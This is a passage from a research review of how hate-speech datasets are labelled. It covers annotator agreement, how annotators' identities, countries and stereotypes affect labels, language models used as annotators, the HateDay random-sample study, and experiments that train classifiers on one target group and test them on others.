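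Reported agreement in MHS may also be higher than agreement among everyone who took part. Sachdeva and colleagues removed annotators who failed quality checks, one of which tested whether they identified targets satisfactorily. If they calculated alpha after this step, it measures agreement only among the annotators who remained.

Annotators in SBIC agreed on the exact target group 80% of the time (alpha 0.50) and on whether a post was offensive 76% of the time (alpha 0.51), so naming the target was about as hard as judging offensiveness. With 80% agreement, an alpha of 0.50 implies that annotators would have matched about 60% of the time by chance, probably because a few answers are very common.

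Mathew and colleagues report an alpha of 0.46 for annotators' agreement on whether posts in HateXplain were hateful, offensive or normal. They give no separate figure for targets, so the reliability of its labels for Arabs and Jews is unknown. The re-annotation of Civil Comments has a kappa, a similar measure, of 0.64 over its first 2,500 comments, but this appears to describe the annotation in general, not the target labels specifically.

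*ParsHate* (2026), a Persian dataset, reports agreement separately for whether a tweet is hateful (kappa 0.69) and for the category of its target (kappa 0.60). The categories are broad ones adapted from the Gab Hate Corpus, such as religion and ethnicity, so agreement on a specific group could well be lower.

Annotators can agree strongly on a wrong label if they share a blind spot, as the Civil Comments raters did with the post on gender dysphoria. Kennedy and colleagues make the same point about ratings in general.

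## How annotators' own identities and language-model annotators affect labels

Whether annotators notice an attack, and how serious they think it is, depends partly on who they are. Most of the English evidence comes from MHS, because its annotators reported their own race, gender, religion, age and politics as well as marking the groups each comment concerned. Researchers can therefore compare, for example, how Black and white annotators rate comments about Black people.

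The MHS annotators were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Kennedy and colleagues paid each worker seven dollars to label 26 comments, with ten ratings and questions about targets for each comment. The median worker finished in 49 minutes, or under two minutes per comment. Six of the 26 comments came from a small reference set shared among all the workers, which helps researchers compare people who otherwise rated different comments.

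### The rating model

If one comment went to four lenient annotators and another to four strict ones, their average ratings would not be comparable. Kennedy and colleagues therefore used a many-facet Rasch model, a method that examiners also use to separate the quality of an essay from the strictness of the person marking it. For each rating, the model has this form:

log(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = comment score − item difficulty − annotator severity − step difficulty

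P<sub>k</sub> is the probability that an annotator gives answer k to a question, and P<sub>k−1</sub> is the probability of the next milder answer. The four terms on the right are:

- **Comment score:** how hateful the comment is.
- **Item difficulty:** how hateful a comment must be to get a high answer on this question. The question about genocide has a higher difficulty than the one about insults.
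- **Annotator severity:** how reluctant this person is to see hate. A "severe" annotator gives milder ratings, as a severe examiner gives lower marks.
- **Step difficulty:** how rare answer k is compared with the answer just below it.

Suppose a comment has a score of 1, the item difficulty is 0.5 and the step difficulty is 0. For an annotator with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1. The odds of the harsher answer are about 2.7 to 1, so the annotator picks it over the milder one 73% of the time. For an annotator with a severity of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0 and the chance is 50%. The model accounts for this difference without changing the comment's score.

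This model gives each annotator a single severity, so it cannot represent someone who is quick to see hate against one group and slow to see it against another.

### Ratings of comments about one's own group

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, looked for such differences in MHS. In one test they fitted the model separately to 19,686 ratings of comments about Black people and 7,333 ratings of comments about white people. They then compared the two severity estimates for each of the 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds.

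For the median Black annotator, the odds of a harsher answer were 1.42 times as high when a comment was about Black people as when an equally hateful comment was about white people. An annotator with a 50% chance of giving the harsher answer to the comment about white people would have a 59% chance with the comment about Black people. For the median white annotator, the ratio was 0.97, almost no difference. Individuals varied widely, and many people in both groups leaned the other way.

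Besides the differences by race, liberals, women, non-religious annotators and queer annotators tended to see more hate in comments about Black people than conservatives, men, Christians and straight annotators did. Income and education made no significant difference.

Another test covered all eight racial groups on the MHS list, using 55,603 ratings. Sachdeva and colleagues added a term to the model for every pairing of annotator race and target race. In most groups, annotators rated comments about their own group more harshly. The effect was statistically significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators, but not for Latino, Native American or Pacific Islander ones. One sentence in the paper describes Black and white annotators as more lenient toward comments about their own group, but this contradicts the paper's results and is presumably a mistake.

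Harsher ratings do not always change the yes-or-no hate-speech label. In one comment, a man argues that women have no need to be funny. Women rated it as significantly more insulting and humiliating than men did, but both groups generally agreed that it was not hate speech. A dataset with only a yes-or-no question would not have recorded this difference.

Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, covered more identities, using 135,556 MHS labels from 8,472 annotators on 39,565 comments. They compared the label (hate, not hate or unsure) that members of a group gave to a comment with the labels other people gave to the same comment. They summarised the comparison in two numbers. Prevalence is the share of comparisons in which the two labels differ. Intensity is the direction of those differences:

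intensity = (times the group's label was more hateful − times it was less hateful) / all differences

If 200 of 1,000 comparisons differ and the group gave the more hateful label in 120 of them, prevalence is 0.2 and intensity is (120 − 80) / 200, also 0.2.

Giorgi and colleagues found that, for 16 of 29 identities, annotators labelled comments about their own group significantly differently from other annotators. For ten of these identities, annotators from the group saw more hate than others did, and for six they saw less. Most intensities were within 0.25 of zero. These results support an own-group effect less strongly than the race results of Sachdeva and colleagues, but the two papers use the same corpus, so they are not independent evidence.

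The method also gives some comments much more weight than others. It compares each annotator from a group with each annotator outside it, so a comment with two of each yields four comparisons and a comment with 100 of each yields 10,000. MHS has 70 reference comments with more than 200 ratings each, and these probably drive many of the results. Some groups of annotators are also very small. For example, the paper reports intensities above 0.9 for transgender women labelling comments about gay, lesbian and bisexual people, but its table of annotators lists only 67 transgender people and does not count women separately.

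Differences between annotator groups look small compared with what annotators have in common. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, analysed 44,813 MHS ratings of comments about people of colour to find the kinds of wording that predict a high hate score. Their model explained 66% of the variation in scores, mostly through wording that predicted high scores whoever the annotator was. Letting the effect of wording differ between white annotators and annotators of colour explained about 1.9% of the remaining variation. They appear to have used the corpus's continuous hate score, which the rating model has already corrected for annotators' severity. If so, the 1.9% is probably too low.

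A program that predicts individual annotators' labels might therefore gain little from knowing who they are. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, found that this information does help on MHS and a second dataset, but mainly under conditions such as plentiful training data and similar annotator backgrounds in the training and test data.

### One insider among three annotators

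Small differences between people can still affect a majority vote. Suppose outsiders flag a certain post with probability 0.5 and members of the targeted group flag it with probability 0.7, all voting independently. With three outsiders, the chance of a majority is 0.50. If a member of the group replaces one of them, a majority can come about in two ways:

- both outsiders flag the post (0.25)
- exactly one outsider flags it and so does the insider (0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35)

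The chance of a majority is 0.60 with one insider, 0.70 with two and 0.78 with three. If the insider's probability were 0.59, in line with the odds ratio of 1.42, one insider would raise the chance only to 0.54.

How often a comment is labeled by a member of the group it targets depends on the pool of annotators. The table uses counts from Giorgi and colleagues, and its last column assumes that four randomly chosen annotators label each comment.

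| Group | Annotators who belong to it | Times annotators marked it as a target | Chance of at least one insider among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4,426 | 27,889 | 95% |
| Black people | 791 | 22,899 | 32% |
| Gay people | 308 | 15,465 | 14% |
| Jewish people | 128 | 6,924 | 6% |
| Muslims | 56 | 12,509 | 3% |
| Middle Eastern people | 51 | 9,450 | 2% |

The third column appears to count individual marks, so it probably overstates the totals for groups that feature in the reference comments. This may be why Middle Eastern people rank third among the racial groups here, behind Black and white people, but fifth or sixth when researchers rank the groups by number of comments.

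The makeup of the annotator pool affects labels even if every group is equally sensitive to attacks on itself. Suppose annotators label a post hateful with probability 0.7 if it attacks their own group and 0.5 otherwise, and three random MHS annotators vote on each post. An attack on women would be labeled hateful 65% of the time, because just over half of the annotators are women. An equally bad attack on Muslims would be labeled hateful 50% of the time, because hardly any annotators are Muslim. If the dataset started with equal numbers of both, it would end up with about 1.3 labeled attacks on women for every one on Muslims. The true gap is probably smaller, since the measured effects are weaker than in this example.

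The same reasoning applies to white people, who make up about three-quarters of MHS annotators and also rate comments about their own group slightly more harshly. A majority vote among randomly chosen Americans therefore slightly increases the hate recorded against the largest group.

### Stereotypes about the targeted group

Annotators also have opinions about groups they don't belong to. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,228 American adults and kept the 857 who passed quality checks, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. The participants used eight-point scales to rate the intelligence, friendliness, helpfulness and violence of a typical member of each of eight groups: women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people.

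Each participant then judged 56 posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, seven about each group, using a short definition of hate speech. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had chosen posts on which the corpus's original annotators disagreed. Participants labelled more posts as hateful when they thought the group was competent, as measured by the intelligence rating. Each extra point on the scale went with 3% more hate labels, so going from the bottom to the top would mean about 23% more. That is about one extra post for a participant who would otherwise have flagged four of the seven. Participants also disagreed less about posts on groups they considered competent. Ratings of warmth, which averaged the other three traits, had no significant effect.

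The effect is modest, and it may be smaller for ordinary posts because these were unusually hard to judge. It could still matter for groups that face contempt as well as hostility. The paper cites psychological research in which Americans stereotype Arabs as both cold and incompetent, but Arabs were not among the eight groups. If the pattern holds for them, untrained annotators would be less likely to flag an attack on Arabs than an equally hostile attack on a group they respect more.

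### Crowd workers and trained annotators

Eighteen research assistants, rather than crowd workers, labelled the Gab Hate Corpus after in-person training with a written manual, and at least three of them labelled each post. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 5,535 posts that mention a social group. They had no survey of the assistants' opinions, so they measured stereotypes by how closely each group's name is associated with words for competence and warmth in English Wikipedia.

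The trained annotators also agreed more on posts about groups that the text associates with competence, but they labelled fewer of these posts as hateful, whereas the untrained participants had labelled more. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that experts concentrate on the groups people usually attack, while novices protect the groups they respect. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that training caused the different results, since one measured personal opinions on 56 difficult posts and the other measured word associations across a whole corpus. The trained annotators may also have been right, if Gab's users attack the less respected groups more.

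According to Sachdeva and colleagues, Waseem (2016) found that crowd workers were more likely than feminist and anti-racist activists to label posts as hate speech. A dataset labelled by activists could therefore have fewer posts marked as hate speech than one labelled by a crowd, even though activists may know more about the groups under attack.

*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) describes cyberbullying research that compared labels from the people who wrote posts about bullying with labels from outside annotators. The outside annotators were more cautious and less likely to pick up implicit references. This is relevant to coded hate against a group, but the writer of a post has the advantage over other group members of knowing what it was meant to say.

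Trained teams are usually small, so each person's habits strongly affect the dataset. The average Gab annotator labelled 5,109 posts, while an MHS worker labelled at most 26 comments. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026), ten annotators with minimal training labelled the same 3,000 Italian comments about immigration. One marked 379 as racist and another marked 1,575, a far larger gap than the average differences between groups in MHS. A majority vote among three annotators could therefore give quite different results depending on which three labelled the post.

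### Language models as annotators

Language models now label posts too, and their ratings also vary with the group a post targets. *Rating the Raters* gave the MHS questions to nine models available by May 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. It kept the comment scores and item difficulties estimated from human ratings, then estimated each model's severity, which puts models and people on the same scale.

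All nine models were less severe than the median human, meaning they rated comments as hateful more readily. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, and so closer to people. The models were especially likely to answer yes when asked whether a comment is hate speech, but generally less likely to find dehumanisation, violence or genocide in it than their overall severity would predict. In a yes-or-no dataset, these models would therefore probably label more comments as hate speech than crowd workers would, but in a dataset of violent threats they might label fewer comments as threats.

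The comparison by target used 5,990 comments and 14 groups. In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group, the model's severity differed significantly from its usual level.

| Target of the comment | How readily the models saw hate, compared with their own average |
|---|---|
| Muslims | more readily, in all nine models |
| Jewish people | more readily, in most models |
| Gay people | less readily, in most models |
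| Black people | generally less readily in the more capable models, more readily in the less capable ones |

If these models rather than people labelled a pool of posts, attacks on Muslims would probably make up a larger share of the recorded hate, and attacks on gay people a smaller share. The table can't show whether the models or the people are more accurate. Very few of the human raters were Muslim, so the models may be overrating the hate in comments about Muslims, or they may be closer to how Muslims would rate them. The human annotators also largely agreed on whom each of the 5,990 comments targeted, so the results may not hold for coded attacks.

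Model labels can also depend on details of the prompt. When *Rating the Raters* asked the same questions in reverse order, the four least capable of the nine models became significantly more severe. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of a harsher answer changed by a factor of 1.84, which is more than the factor of 1.42 between Black annotators' ratings of comments about Black and white people.

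### Models told to answer as a member of a group

A researcher who cannot recruit Muslim annotators might use a persona prompt, which in this case would tell a language model to answer as a Muslim. Giorgi and colleagues tried persona prompts on all of MHS. For each of the 136,000 human labels, they gave Solar, a model with about ten billion parameters, the annotator's race, age, religion and other details, and asked it to judge the same comment.

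Giving the model personas changed its labels little. Giorgi and colleagues compared 1,950 combinations of an annotator characteristic and a target characteristic. Human annotators' labels differed significantly in 900 of them (46%), and the personas' labels in 65 (3%). In the 36 combinations where both differed, the size of the personas' difference was almost unrelated to the size of the humans' difference (a correlation of −0.1). Three other small models gave similar results. All four models are several years behind current ones, so newer models might imitate groups better.

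Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, used newer models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. They took 1,200 statements from ToxiGen, about 200 for each of six groups, and had the models label each statement while playing a member of the targeted group and while playing a member of a majority group. The simple prompt named only the identity. For the detailed prompt, a program searched Wikipedia for background on the statement and wrote a character with beliefs and a life story. The table gives Gemini's macro F1, measured against ToxiGen's human labels.

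| Target group | No persona | Simple, insider | Simple, outsider | Detailed, insider | Detailed, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 79.5 | 76.3 | 75.5 | 80.9 | 85.7 |
| Mexicans | 63.9 | 58.5 | 56.3 | 72.9 | 74.5 |
| Muslims | 71.5 | 64.8 | 63.5 | 63.7 | 57.9 |
| Jewish people | 65.6 | 63.1 | 62.7 | 65.0 | 60.2 |
| LGBTQ people | 66.9 | 63.9 | 57.4 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| Women | 75.6 | 68.1 | 62.3 | 82.2 | 73.1 |

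With the simple prompt, Gemini did better with the insider persona than the outsider persona for every group, although the gap for Jewish people was less than half a point. But it did best for all six groups with no persona. Gajewska and colleagues write that results without a persona typically fall between those of insiders and outsiders, which does not fit these figures. Much of the problem is that Gemini flagged fewer statements as hateful when given a persona. It missed 48% of the hateful statements about Muslims with no persona, 59% with a Muslim persona and 61% with a Catholic one.

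The detailed insider persona did better than the plain model for four groups, but not for Muslims or Jewish people. The improvement may come more from the extra Wikipedia text than from the identity, because the detailed white persona did better than the detailed Black one on statements about Black people. The scores measure agreement with the crowd workers who labelled ToxiGen, so if those workers missed attacks that Muslims would notice, a persona that flagged them would score lower.

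### Who decides which group a post attacks

Nearly all of these studies measure how hateful people or models find a post whose target has already been identified. Sachdeva and colleagues sorted MHS comments by the annotators' own target labels before comparing ratings. Gajewska and colleagues used the target recorded in ToxiGen, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues selected posts that mentioned one of their eight groups, and *Rating the Raters* required broad human agreement on the target. If outsiders do not recognise that a post attacks Jews, for example, such a study could exclude it before comparing insiders with outsiders.

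Annotators' identities could affect which targets they name more than how they rate posts. Suppose a post uses coded language to refer to a conspiracy theory about Jews, and each non-Jewish annotator has a 30% chance of marking Jews as the target, while a Jewish annotator has a 90% chance. A majority of three non-Jewish annotators would name the group 22% of the time. Replacing one of them with a Jewish annotator would raise this to 47%. No study described here has measured the real probabilities. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that the targets annotators name may vary with their identities, but leave the question to later research. Giorgi and colleagues asked their models to list each comment's targets but analysed only the hate labels.

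MHS could support a first test, since it records its annotators' identities and the groups each annotator marked. At the average rate of marking, its 128 Jewish annotators would have rated about 100 comments that they or others marked as about Jews, and its 56 Muslim annotators about 80 marked as about Muslims. Those samples might be large enough to detect a large difference in how often annotators inside and outside a group mark it, but they are too small to show which kinds of attack outsiders miss. A proper test would need many more annotators from the targeted groups, all reading the same posts as the outsiders.

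## Country differences and random samples of ordinary posts

American workers labelled MHS, and many of the posts in English datasets come from Americans. But people speak English in dozens of countries, and they don't all attack the same groups. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu et al., 2024) gives the example of the Fulani, a West African ethnic group that is a major target of online hate in Nigeria but not in the United States or Britain. HateXplain, MHS and Civil Comments have no label for the Fulani, so an attack on them would at best go under a broader label, such as "African" in HateXplain.

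### Where the authors of English posts live

Tonneau and colleagues gathered 75 hate-speech datasets in eight languages, 29 of them English. Fifteen of the English datasets contain tweets, and for nine of these they obtained the IDs needed to look up the tweets. If a tweet had map coordinates, they used those to find its country. Otherwise, they used a Google service to convert the location in the author's profile to a country. They checked 50 of the service's results for English profiles, and 92% were correct. They identified a country for 50,116 tweets, or 8% of all posts in the English datasets.

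Tonneau and colleagues found that most of the people who wrote the posts, among those they could locate, live in the United States or the United Kingdom. Compared with all English speakers and with English-speaking users of Facebook and Instagram, the datasets over-represent the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and under-represent India, Nigeria and Pakistan.

Part of the cause is Twitter itself, whose English-speaking users also live mostly in richer countries. Each country's share of post authors in the datasets has a correlation of 0.99 with its share of Twitter's English-speaking users. Tonneau and colleagues still found large gaps between the two shares, so the high correlation doesn't mean that dataset makers sampled Twitter evenly. One very large country can produce a high correlation on its own, as in this invented example.

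| Country | Share of Twitter's English-speaking users | Share of authors in the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 60% |
| B | 12% | 16% |
| C | 8% | 3% |
| D | 5% | 2% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99, but the datasets have fewer than half as many authors from C and D as an even sample would. Creators of Arabic and Spanish datasets often choose a country, for instance by searching for Chilean slang. Creators of English datasets almost never mention one, so the tilt of these datasets toward the United States is probably unintended.

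The 50,116 tweets are not a random 8% sample. They include none from Davidson and colleagues or Founta and colleagues, two of the most widely used datasets. Toraman and colleagues' (2022) collection of 100,000 English tweets is much larger than the other eight and probably strongly affects the result. People in some countries may also be more willing to state where they live. Still, the bias would have to be enormous to hide a large Indian or Nigerian share, and the datasets' creators report nothing that suggests one.

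The origin of the annotators is even less clear. No English dataset made from real posts gives the origin of both its posts and its annotators. Most creators name only the platform the posts came from and the website where they hired annotators. About two-thirds of Arabic and Spanish datasets give both origins, and the two at least partly match. Founta and colleagues are among the few who report where the annotators of their English dataset came from, and 48% of those annotators were in Venezuela.

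Annotators can misjudge posts from another country. For example, a short form of "Pakistani" is neutral in Pakistan but a racial slur in Britain. A British annotator might mark a harmless Pakistani post as hateful, and a Pakistani annotator might miss the slur in a British post.

### The same posts labelled in five countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 posts to measure how much an annotator's country affects the labels. They named the resulting dataset CREHate and described it in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*.

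They took 980 of the posts from SBIC, balanced across its target categories. SBIC mostly reflects North America, so for the other 600 posts they asked residents of the other four countries which groups people there commonly attack and what words the attackers use. They then searched Reddit and the YouTube channels of local news outlets for those words. The local posts concern groups that seldom appear in American data, such as Lebanese Australians, Malays and Filipinos in Singapore, and Afrikaners in South Africa.

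Five annotators from each country read every post, and a majority vote decided that country's label. All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts and four agreed on another 25.5%. On the rest, the countries split three to two.

Any two groups of five people will disagree on some posts, whatever their nationality. To measure how often, Lee and colleagues randomly drew two groups of five from each post's 25 annotations and compared the groups' majority labels. They repeated this 100,000 times.

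| Groups compared | Same label |
|---|---|
| Australia and Britain (the closest pair) | 83.7% |
| Two random groups | 81% |
| Average pair of countries | 78.8% |
| Singapore and South Africa (the furthest pair) | 74.0% |

Annotators from two different countries disagreed on 21% of posts, and random groups disagreed on 19%. Nationality adds only about two percentage points to average disagreement, but seven for Singapore and South Africa.

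Those two countries also had the least agreement among their annotators, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34 and 0.35, compared with 0.41 to 0.46 in the other three. If five people often disagree, their majority vote depends partly on chance, so Singapore and South Africa would match each other less often even if their cultures were identical. Lee and colleagues also recruited annotators through Tictag in Singapore, Mechanical Turk in the United States and Prolific in the other three countries. Some of the seven points may come from the different websites and from chance in the votes.

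Pairs of countries agreed less often on the posts collected from the four countries (76% on average) than on the SBIC posts (80%). In one comment from Singapore, the writer complains that Malays think they are holier than other people. Most Australian and British annotators labelled it hateful and most Singaporean annotators did not, so whether it counts as an attack on Malays depends on where the annotators live. Singaporeans know the local context better, but Malays are a minority in Singapore and might have voted differently from other Singaporeans. Lee and colleagues did not compare ethnic groups within a country.

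Two of the researchers also read 400 of the 692 disputed posts to find out why annotators from different countries disagreed. They attributed 44% of the disagreement to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 38% to subjective reactions, most often the annotators' opinions on a divisive subject. Opinions mattered more for the local posts, many of which are comments on news videos.

Language models used as annotators may agree more with people from one country than another. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched the American label on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean label on 74.7%. Noisy Singaporean votes do not fully explain the gap, because on posts where all five annotators from a country agreed, GPT-4 still matched the Americans 95% of the time and the Singaporeans 87%. Asking whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" did not help. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so newer models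 may do better.

### A random sample of one day on Twitter

Lee and colleagues selected their local posts by keyword and kept the hateful share near half, so CREHate can't show which groups people in each country attack most. Researchers need a random sample of ordinary posts to measure that.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) randomly samples 240,000 tweets from all 375 million public tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, after removing retweets. It has 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages, including English, and another 20,000 from each of the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya, where English is the main language on Twitter.

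Each sample had its own three annotators, who practised on older hate-speech posts until their alpha reached 0.7. They then marked every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. For hateful tweets they typed the target's name rather than choosing from a list, so they could name any group. The researchers sorted these names into politics, religion, race (with ethnicity and national origin), sexual orientation, gender, and a small "other" category that includes caste, age, disability and social class.

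All three annotators gave the same label to 93.4% of the tweets, mainly because most tweets are plainly neutral. But Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), who enlarged HateDay to 540,000 tweets in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, report a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of only 0.50 for the same three-way choice, and 0.42 for the English sample.

On average, 0.7% of the tweets in the original HateDay samples are hateful, compared with 8% of HateXplain's keyword-selected tweets. Hate is so rare in a random sample that few researchers can label enough tweets to study small groups this way. If 0.29% of tweets are hateful, which is the average in the enlarged version of HateDay, and 5% of those attack a certain group, then about one tweet in 6,900 attacks that group. Finding 100 of them would take about 690,000 tweets and, with three annotators each, more than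 two million labels. Tonneau and colleagues collected 1.6 million labels for all 12 samples of the enlarged version, which they describe as the largest manual annotation effort in hate-speech research.

One strength of HateDay is that the original collectors saved the tweets about ten minutes after posting, before most deletions. People who download tweets from a dataset's ID numbers get them much later. When the 2026 team looked for the same tweets after five months, 20.4% of the hateful ones had disappeared. Non-hateful tweets had disappeared almost as often, with a gap of 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points depending on the estimation method. This suggests that datasets released as ID numbers shrink, but that on Twitter in 2022 they would have lost hateful and non-hateful posts at similar rates.

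### Targets in the English samples

The table covers the five English samples. Its last column comes from the enlarged version, which has 45,000 tweets per sample and does not count attacks on political groups as hate.

| Sample | Hateful share in the original | Targets in the original | Hateful tweets in the enlarged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, any country | under 2% | politics is common | 114 |
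| United States | under 2% | politics is common | 137 |
| India | 1.7% | religion is 41% of hate, mostly against Muslims; some is about caste | 294 |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | politics is less common than in the English and US samples | 107 |
| Kenya | 0.2% | no religious hate | 117 |

The Indian sample has the most hate, and it is the only one in which annotators found hatred based on caste, which definitions in English datasets seldom mention. About 340 of its tweets (1.7%) are hateful, so the 41% figure is fairly reliable, with a margin of error of about five points either way.

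The Kenyan figures are imprecise because the original sample has only 31 hateful tweets. If 9% of hate on Kenyan Twitter were religious, a random set of 31 hateful tweets would contain no religious hate about one time in 20. A category that made up 30% of the sample could make up from about 14% to 46% of hate on Kenyan Twitter. The enlarged version has more hateful tweets partly because a third of its tweets come from a second sample, weighted toward posts that quickly drew likes and replies. Hate seems to be more common in that second sample.

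Country samples also depend on what people write in their profiles. Tonneau and colleagues could identify a country for only about a quarter of users, so the four country samples are less representative than the language samples.

The English sample in *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is too small to show how much hate targets Jewish people or Arabs. Even in the enlarged version, a group targeted by 5% of the hateful tweets would have about six. The published categories are also broad, but the data card lists a column with the target groups as the annotators named them, so researchers can count individual groups in larger samples such as the Indian one.

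### Dataset focus and real targets

Tonneau and colleagues used HateDay to test whether detection works better where existing datasets cover the groups that people attack. For each sample, they combined the academic datasets available for that language or country and worked out how much these focus on each target category. They then compared this with the mix of targets in the HateDay sample. The measure they used, cosine similarity, treats each mix as a list of numbers. For two lists a and b with three categories each:

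similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²))

The result is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they share no category. The example below compares three invented datasets with the hate in an invented country.

| | Politics | Gender | Religion | Similarity to real hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real hate | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Dataset A | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.57 |
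| Dataset B | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.98 |
| Dataset C | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.98 |

For dataset A, the numerator is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.25. The denominator is 0.678 × 0.648, or 0.44, so the cosine similarity is 0.57. Dataset C has no examples of religious hate but scores as high as B. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest categories, so a high score is weak evidence that a dataset covers small groups.

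They measured detection with average precision, which is the average of a classifier's precision at each level of recall as researchers lower its cut-off. A classifier that scores tweets at random gets an average precision close to the share of hateful tweets, about 0.7% here.

Across the 12 samples, the correlation between similarity and average precision is 0.76 (p = 0.003). The correlation between the amount of labelled data and average precision is −0.47, which is not statistically significant. For example, English has about 623,000 labelled posts, and the best detector gets an average precision of 10 on the English tweets. French has about 25,000 labelled posts, and the best detector gets 38.

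These results suggest that covering the right targets matters more than the number of posts, but they come from only 12 samples. If the samples were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.33 to 0.93 for the first correlation and from −0.82 to 0.14 for the second, so more data could still have a small benefit. But the English and US samples share the same academic datasets and come from overlapping populations, so there are closer to 11 separate cases than 12. For some countries, the measured focus depends on a handful of datasets, so a single new project could change it a lot. The Kenyan point depends on the mix of targets in 31 tweets.

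Tonneau and colleagues tested Google's Perspective, using its score for identity attacks, and open detectors that anyone can download.

| Sample | Perspective (average precision) | Best open model (average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 9 |
| United States | 12 | 10 |
| India | 43 | 8 |
| Nigeria | 9 | 31 |
| Kenya | 9 | none available |

Perspective is the best trained detector in ten of the 12 samples, including seven of the eight languages. Google built it with its own data, so academic datasets are unlikely to explain where it succeeds or fails. Google's data may have the same gaps as the academic datasets, in which case the similarity score would still indicate which languages and targets the whole field has neglected. Nigeria is the clearest case of an open model doing better. The margin was wide, but the sample contained only about 60 hateful tweets.

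Average precision also tends to rise when hate is more common. India has the most hate and the highest score, while Kenya has the least hate and one of the lowest scores. How common hate is cannot be the whole explanation, because Nigeria has less hate than Germany's language sample (0.3% against 1.0%) but a higher best score (31 against 19). Still, the 0.76 is not corrected for how common hate is, so it may partly reflect those differences.

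The tweets that detectors missed are a more direct test. Tonneau and colleagues counted a hateful tweet as missed if the best detector did not score it in the top 1%. Political hate made up a larger share of missed tweets than of all hateful tweets in 10 of the 12 samples, which fits the idea that detectors do worse on targets that datasets neglect. But gender-based hate was also over-represented among missed tweets in seven samples, even though gender is one of the categories that datasets cover most, so coverage is not the only reason detectors miss a category.

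### Political hate

The datasets and the tweets differ most on politics. Political hate makes up 66% of the hate in the German sample and is common in the English, Spanish, Portuguese, Indonesian and US samples, while most academic datasets focus on other targets. Whether this is a gap depends on the definition of hate speech. For example, one German tweet compares Green party supporters to vermin. HateDay's annotators labelled it hateful, but Twitter's rules at the time did not protect political affiliation, so under those rules it is only offensive.

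The 2026 version follows Twitter's rules. Averaged over the eight languages, 0.29% of its tweets are hateful, compared with 0.7% in the original. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the original figure includes the four country samples, and in the new version the lead researcher checked every tweet that any annotator had marked as hateful. With politics excluded, the most common targets are race, ethnicity or national origin, followed by gender. These are also the two categories that datasets most often set out to cover.

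The similarity score can depend heavily on whether politics is counted. If only gender and religion count in the invented example, dataset A's score rises from 0.57 to 0.94, B's falls slightly to 0.96, and C's falls to 0.95. Dataset A looked badly matched to real hate only because it had so little political content. Leaving out politics could also change the scores for the real samples, and the German score would probably change the most.

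A study that leaves out attacks on voters will miss much of the hostility that social media users see, but a classifier trained to flag those attacks would remove posts that platforms such as Meta permit. The mix of targets in a dataset should therefore match the mix under the rules that the dataset's users will apply.

The mix of targets in HateDay also comes from a single day on Twitter, before the platform changed owners in October 2022 and before the Hamas attacks of October 2023. The groups might have ranked differently soon after a major event. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that the composition of hate may vary over time.

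The enlarged file has one label that counts political hate and another that leaves it out, so researchers can recompute the 12 similarity scores and the correlation under both definitions. If the correlation stayed near 0.76 with political hate excluded, that would be much better evidence that covering the right groups improves detection. If it fell sharply, the original result would mostly show that detectors trained to find attacks on race, gender and religion do poorly on insults to political opponents.

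## Training experiments on uneven target coverage

Researchers can test whether covering the right groups improves detection by changing the training data and measuring the effect on the classifier. This is a more direct test than the HateDay correlation, which cannot show causation.

### Training on one group and testing on another

In 2022, Yoder and colleagues built a separate corpus for each of ten target groups, trained classifiers on each corpus and tested them on all ten. For each group, they took equal numbers of hateful posts from Civil Comments, SBIC, MHS and HateXplain. Otherwise, a corpus about Jews would have come mostly from Gab and one about women mostly from elsewhere, and differences between platforms could have been mistaken for differences between targets. When a dataset had too few posts about a group, they repeated posts, using each at most twice. In every corpus, 30%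 of the posts were hateful, and the rest concerned either the same group or no group.

The training corpora ranged from 27,960 posts for women to 1,816 for Christians, with 5,080 for Jews. The classifiers, versions of a small language model called DistilBERT, often scored above 70 F1 on the group they had trained on and below 40 on other groups. Flagging every post in these test sets would give a precision of 30% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 46. By this measure, some classifiers were less useful on an unfamiliar group than flagging everything.

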